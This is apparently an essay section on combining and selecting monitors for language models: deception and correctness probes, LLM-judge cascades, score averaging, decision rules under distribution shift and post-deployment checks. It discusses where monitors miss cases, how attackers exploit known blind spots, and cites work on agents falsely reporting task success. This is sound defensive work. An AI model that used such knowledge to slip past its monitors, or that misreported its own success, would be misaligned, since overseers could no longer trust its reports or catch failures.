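Natarajan and colleagues recommend deploying probes that match the kinds of deception an organisation fears. If a team ran all 16 of their targeted probes with a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, and the false alarms were independent, each probe would be limited to a rate of 0.063%, or about one in 1,600 good cases. But six of the probes had highly correlated scores, so the team could keep one of those six and lose little.

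The opposite rule is to flag a case only if every monitor flags it. Three independent monitors could each have a 21.5% false-alarm rate, and their combined rate would be only 1%. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends flagging on any alarm if the monitors miss different bad cases, and requiring them all to agree if they raise different false alarms. In its small experiment, requiring a feature-based monitor and a hand-written rule to agree removed every false alarm without missing any bad cases. This was an easy case because the rule had been written for the sentence patterns used in the test.

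Checking for agreement can also require few model calls. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at the education company MagicSchool, where real failures had become so rare that even a 1% false-alarm rate overwhelmed the reviewers. For critical cases, the company uses a panel of language-model judges and stops as soon as one passes the answer, so most good answers need only about one call.

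### Averaging the scores

Averaging the monitors' scores takes into account how strongly each monitor fires, which a vote ignores. The scores first have to be converted to a common scale, for example by replacing each one with its rank among that monitor's scores on past cases. Otherwise the monitor with the widest range of scores dominates the average.

Suppose each of k monitors has random errors with the same variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the average, as a share of one monitor's variance, is

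(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the monitors' errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, averaging three monitors leaves 33% of a single monitor's error variance when r = 0 and 87% when r = 0.8. Adding more monitors at r = 0.8 can never bring this below 80%, because averaging does not reduce error that all the monitors share.

A team can average probes from several layers instead of choosing one layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues train one probe on each of six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and average those whose training loss is below 0.6. A probe that always output 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, so the cutoff excludes probes that have learned very little.

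Mixing different kinds of monitor seems to help more than adding similar ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a probe with a small language-model classifier to stop jailbreaks, and the pair let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Pairing two language-model classifiers of different sizes brought only modest gains. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all of them were trained on the same data.

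Combining monitors can still bring only a small gain. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies how to detect software agents that report success on a task they have not completed. A detector that takes little compute and a language-model judge had a correlation of 0.41, and a weighted average of the two raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

When the candidates are more alike, combining them may not beat the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The best single model got 90.5% right and a majority vote got 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) similarly found that groups of detectors gave steadier results than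 single detectors but never beat the best single detector.

These comparisons put voting at a slight disadvantage, because the best model can be identified only after the answers are scored, and the vote on Colombian law included weak models. A team with tied monitors has no weak candidates and no known best one, so the steadier results from voting may be worth having. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, which limits what a team can gain by combining its top candidates.

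### Combining entropy with a correctness probe

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested a natural pairing: semantic entropy (how much sampled answers vary in meaning) and a probe trained on right and wrong answers. They combined the two with a logistic regression that takes both scores as inputs. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

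| Language model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined | Correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

Gemma is the case closest to a tie. Its two monitors have the same AUROC and the lowest correlation, and combining them works better than using either alone. On Qwen, many answers had an entropy of zero because the samples all agreed, but some of those answers were wrong. The probe often gave these wrong answers a higher risk score.

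On Llama and Ministral, a team would have done better with semantic entropy alone. With Ministral on medical questions, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. Across four models and three datasets, the combination beat semantic entropy in only five of the 12 cases. Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining generally helps, and the combination did beat the simplest entropy measure, the average log probability of the tokens, in 10 cases. Each test set has only about 150 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

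Adding a second score can make a monitor worse. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the combination on the same examples as the probe. The probe looks more reliable on those examples than it will on new ones, so the regression gives it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild. A team can avoid it by fitting the combination on examples not used to train any of the monitors.

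### Relying less on a probe far from its training data

A fixed combination gives a probe the same weight on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. As an answer's activations get further from the training data, the hybrid back-off of Stacey and colleagues shifts weight from the probe to sequence probability, which needs no training.

It measures this distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose activations have two numbers, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5 in the training data. An answer whose first number is 2 away from the average is only half a standard deviation out, which is ordinary. An answer whose second number is 2 away from the average is four standard deviations out, so its Mahalanobis distance is much larger.

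The method then ranks the answer's distance among those of the training examples. Let R be the rank divided by the number of training examples plus one, so R is near 0 for the most typical answers and near 1 for the strangest. The weight on sequence probability is

R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

and the probe gets the rest. With 1,800 training examples, an answer further out than 360 of them has R = 361/1,801, or 0.20. Sequence probability then gets a weight of 0.70 and the probe gets 0.30. Any answer beyond the middle of the training distances gets no contribution from the probe at all. Even if new answers were exactly as spread out as the training examples, the probe's average weight would be only one eighth.

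These are the average PRRs on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | Probe | Sequence probability | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Nine others | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Medical questions | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Three summary sets | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One summary set | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The hybrid beats both of its parts in the first two rows. In the other three, it correctly switches to sequence probability. The benefit was smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where the hybrid scored 0.67 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on nine other datasets, while sequence probability scored 0.64 in both cases.

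On longer outputs, the hybrid falls back on a score that doesn't work. The hybrid's PRR on familiar data was 0.20 with Llama and 0.03 with Gemma, while the probe alone scored 0.32 with both. After any of the four shifts, the hybrid scored between −0.10 and 0.03. A team should therefore check that the fallback works on the kind of answer the team expects to monitor.

The hybrid also converts both scores to ranks within the whole test set, which a live monitor does not have. A team could instead rank each new answer against a stored sample of recent traffic, but would have to test whether that works equally well.

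### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger check

A monitor that takes little compute can also handle the easy cases and send the rest to one that takes more. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used probes as a first filter for language-model monitors, and Kramár and colleagues built a similar cascade for cyberattack requests to Gemini. Their cascade has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one are flagged, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between.

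The researchers compared monitors by a weighted error, which was 2.04% for Flash alone and 2.64% for the probe alone. The cascade had a lower error than either, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The paper mostly reports that the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3%. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

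The error depends heavily on which prompts are sent to Flash. Sending a random 8% would give an error of about 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%, hardly better than the probe's 2.64% alone. Sending more than the best share of prompts raised the error again, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

A cascade can't correct mistakes that the probe makes confidently. If a new kind of attack gets a very low score, the cascade never sends it to Flash. Running several of the tied monitors together can help, because one may flag a case that another confidently passes. *HydroJEV* (2026) uses this idea to screen water networks for attacks and faults. It accepts a verdict of harmless only when two quick checks agree, and sends everything else to a language model.

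Sending a case to Flash whenever any monitor fires also eases the false-alarm problem. Three independent monitors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would send on 2.97% of good cases. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short harmless security questions. If it wrongly flagged about the same share of the good cases it received, the final false-alarm rate would be 0.42%, and the team would not have to tighten any thresholds. Bad cases would still get through if all three monitors missed them or Flash wrongly cleared them.

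### Choosing one monitor by a stated rule

Sometimes a team can run only one monitor, or its tests show that the candidates share too many errors for a combination to be worthwhile. Suppose three monitors tie on validation at the same false-alarm rate. The team has also measured the percentage of bad cases they miss on new topics (a small shift), new tasks (medium) and long agent transcripts (large). These numbers are invented:

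| Monitor | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| C | 22 | 28 | 33 |

No monitor is best everywhere, so the choice depends on the rule.

**Expected loss** weights each column by how likely the shift is. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, A's expected miss rate is 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 14.0%. The rate is 17.75% for B and 23.45% for C, so A is the best choice under this rule.

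**Worst case** looks only at each monitor's highest miss rate. These are 60, 40 and 33, so it picks C.

**Minimax regret** selects the monitor with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is a monitor's miss rate minus the lowest miss rate any candidate achieves on the same shift. The lowest miss rates in the three columns are 10, 20 and 33. A's regrets are therefore 0, 0 and 27, B's are 5, 5 and 7, and C's are 12, 8 and 0. B is the choice under this rule because its largest regret is only 7.

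### What each rule assumes

Minimizing expected loss requires probabilities, but they can be rough. If the relative odds of the small and medium shifts stay the same, A is the best choice when the probability of the large shift is below 20%, B is best from 20% to about 48%, and C is best above that. A team that estimates this probability at about 5% would still choose correctly if the true figure were three times as high. The rule suits a monitor for everyday hallucinations, where each miss does modest harm, the misses add up, and past traffic gives some idea of what to expect.

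It works poorly when someone is trying to get past the monitor. Attackers who learn that A misses 60% of bad cases in long transcripts will send long transcripts, and the 5% estimate from past traffic will no longer apply. The worst-case rule makes more sense there, especially if a single miss could be catastrophic. Its weakness is that one very hard scenario can determine the choice, even if no monitor does well in it.

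*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which minimizing worst-case error and minimizing worst-case regret lead to different choices. A single number must predict the output of two sources, and its error is squared. The first source always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. Guessing 0.3 gives average errors of 0.04 and 0.29, while guessing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Of these two guesses, the worst-case rule picks 0.6 because 0.26 is less than 0.29. But no guess can bring the average error on the second source below 0.25. Minimax regret subtracts this unavoidable error and picks 0.3, which is much better on the first source and only slightly worse on the second.

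Minimax regret therefore suits a team that can't estimate probabilities and expects some shifts to be hard for every monitor, for example because the labels under those shifts are unreliable. But its choice can depend on monitors that nobody would deploy. Suppose the team adds a monitor D that misses 60%, 60% and 20%. The best miss rate under a large shift is now 20%, so B's largest regret rises to 20 points and C's only to 13. The choice switches from B to C, although D's largest regret is 50 points. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case where minimax regret selects a model that is barely better on one distribution and far worse on the other.

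A team can reasonably defend any of the three rules, so it should write down its rule, its list of shifts and any probabilities before it sees the results.

### Error weights are a value judgement

The example holds the false-alarm rate fixed, but a distribution shift usually changes that rate too, so the team has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that look like attacks a weight of 2.

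These weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so each missed attack counts for more than the weights seem to suggest. In the validation data, one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. If 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, about 10,000 false alarms count as much as 100 missed attacks, which makes one miss as bad as about 100 false alarms. If only 10 in a million are attacks, the same weights make one miss as bad as about 10,000 false alarms. A team should do this conversion before it adopts someone else's weights.

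The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because too many attacks were getting through. They published both sets of results. Flash has the lowest error of any single classifier when the weight is 5, but falls to eighth when it is 1. The lower weight also moves a plain attention probe that misses 92% of long attacks from ninth to third, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

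The people responsible for the service have to decide how many interrupted users are as bad as one missed attack, because no experiment can determine that. Ideally, they would consult the people whom each kind of mistake would harm.

### When another test is worth more than a choice

Another test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. With the probabilities above, A's expected miss rate is 3.75 points lower than B's. Because the large shift has a weight of only 0.05, A would have to miss 135% of bad cases there for B to have the lower expected miss rate. That is impossible, so no further test on long transcripts could change the choice under expected loss.

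Under the worst-case rule, the same test could decide the choice. If the team had only 100 bad cases from long transcripts, B's 40% and C's 33% would each have a standard error of about 5 points. The 7-point gap could easily be noise, and a few hundred more labelled cases might reverse the choice.

The team can also calculate the most it could gain from knowing in advance which shift will occur. It would then use A for small and medium shifts and C for large ones, for an expected miss rate of 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 33, or 12.65%. That is only 1.35 points lower than choosing A now. If the probabilities were 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, the best immediate choice would be B, with an expected miss rate of 24.5%. Knowing what users will do would then reduce the rate to 18.9%, a gain of 5.6 points, or about four times as much.

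If the test needs labels and they are scarce, the team can again use them on cases where the candidates disagree. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) measures disagreement only among near-best models, so that poor ones do not influence which cases people label.

Until a monitor is deployed, the service misses every bad case, so the team should usually deploy the current favourite and continue testing while it runs.

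### Revising the choice after deployment

A team can revise its choice only if it has kept what it needs to compare the candidates again. At a minimum, it should store:

- the chosen monitor and the runners-up, with their weights, thresholds and exact versions
- the validation and stress-test results, with the number of cases behind each
- the decision rule, the error weights, and the shifts and probabilities it assumed
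- the results that would make it switch

The monitors that were not chosen can keep scoring live traffic without affecting users. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes methods that treat growing disagreement between models as a sign that a deployed model is getting worse. If two monitors disagreed on 0.5% of cases at launch and now disagree on 2%, the team should label some of the new disagreements. A steady disagreement rate is less informative, because monitors that rely on the same surface cue can fail together.

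Changes in the traffic itself are easy to detect but hard to interpret. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model, and that labels often arrive late or never. It suggests reproducing the shift on data that already have labels. For example, one of the two hallucination detectors in the earlier stratified test missed 5% of hallucinations in long answers and 45% in short ones. If the share of hallucinations that occur in short answers rises from 25% to 75%, the detector's overall miss rate rises from 15% to 35%. The team can calculate this without new labels, provided the answers have changed only in length.

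Leest and colleagues also distinguish real changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, which call for different responses. If a software update changes how the service formats its prompts, the team may need to fix the formatting instead of replacing the monitor.

The team still needs to label some new cases, including some that no monitor flagged. Random sampling finds few misses. If one case in 1,000 is bad and the monitor misses 20% of them, only about one in 5,000 unflagged cases is a miss. The team can sample more heavily from cases that scored just below the threshold or that a runner-up flagged, then weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling.

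The team choosing a monitor also has to decide how many weeks of labelled disagreements to use. With 50 a week, one week's estimate of how often the deployed monitor is right has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Using sixteen weeks would reduce that to under 2 points, but might include traffic from before a new product launched. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) gives a method for choosing this window from the data when comparing two models.

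A cascade needs its own checks. If the share of prompts sent to the stronger model increases from 8% to 40%, the cost rises about fivefold. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a cascade can start to lose money this way without anyone noticing. MagicSchool keeps a pool of severe failures to check that its evaluators still catch them, and any team could run the same check after changing a threshold or a model.

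In the three-monitor example, the probabilities can also stand for each shift's share of bad cases. A then has the lowest expected loss unless long transcripts make up more than 20% of bad cases. The team can record this threshold when it deploys A, and switch to B once the labelled samples put the share clearly above 20%, rather than after one unusual week.
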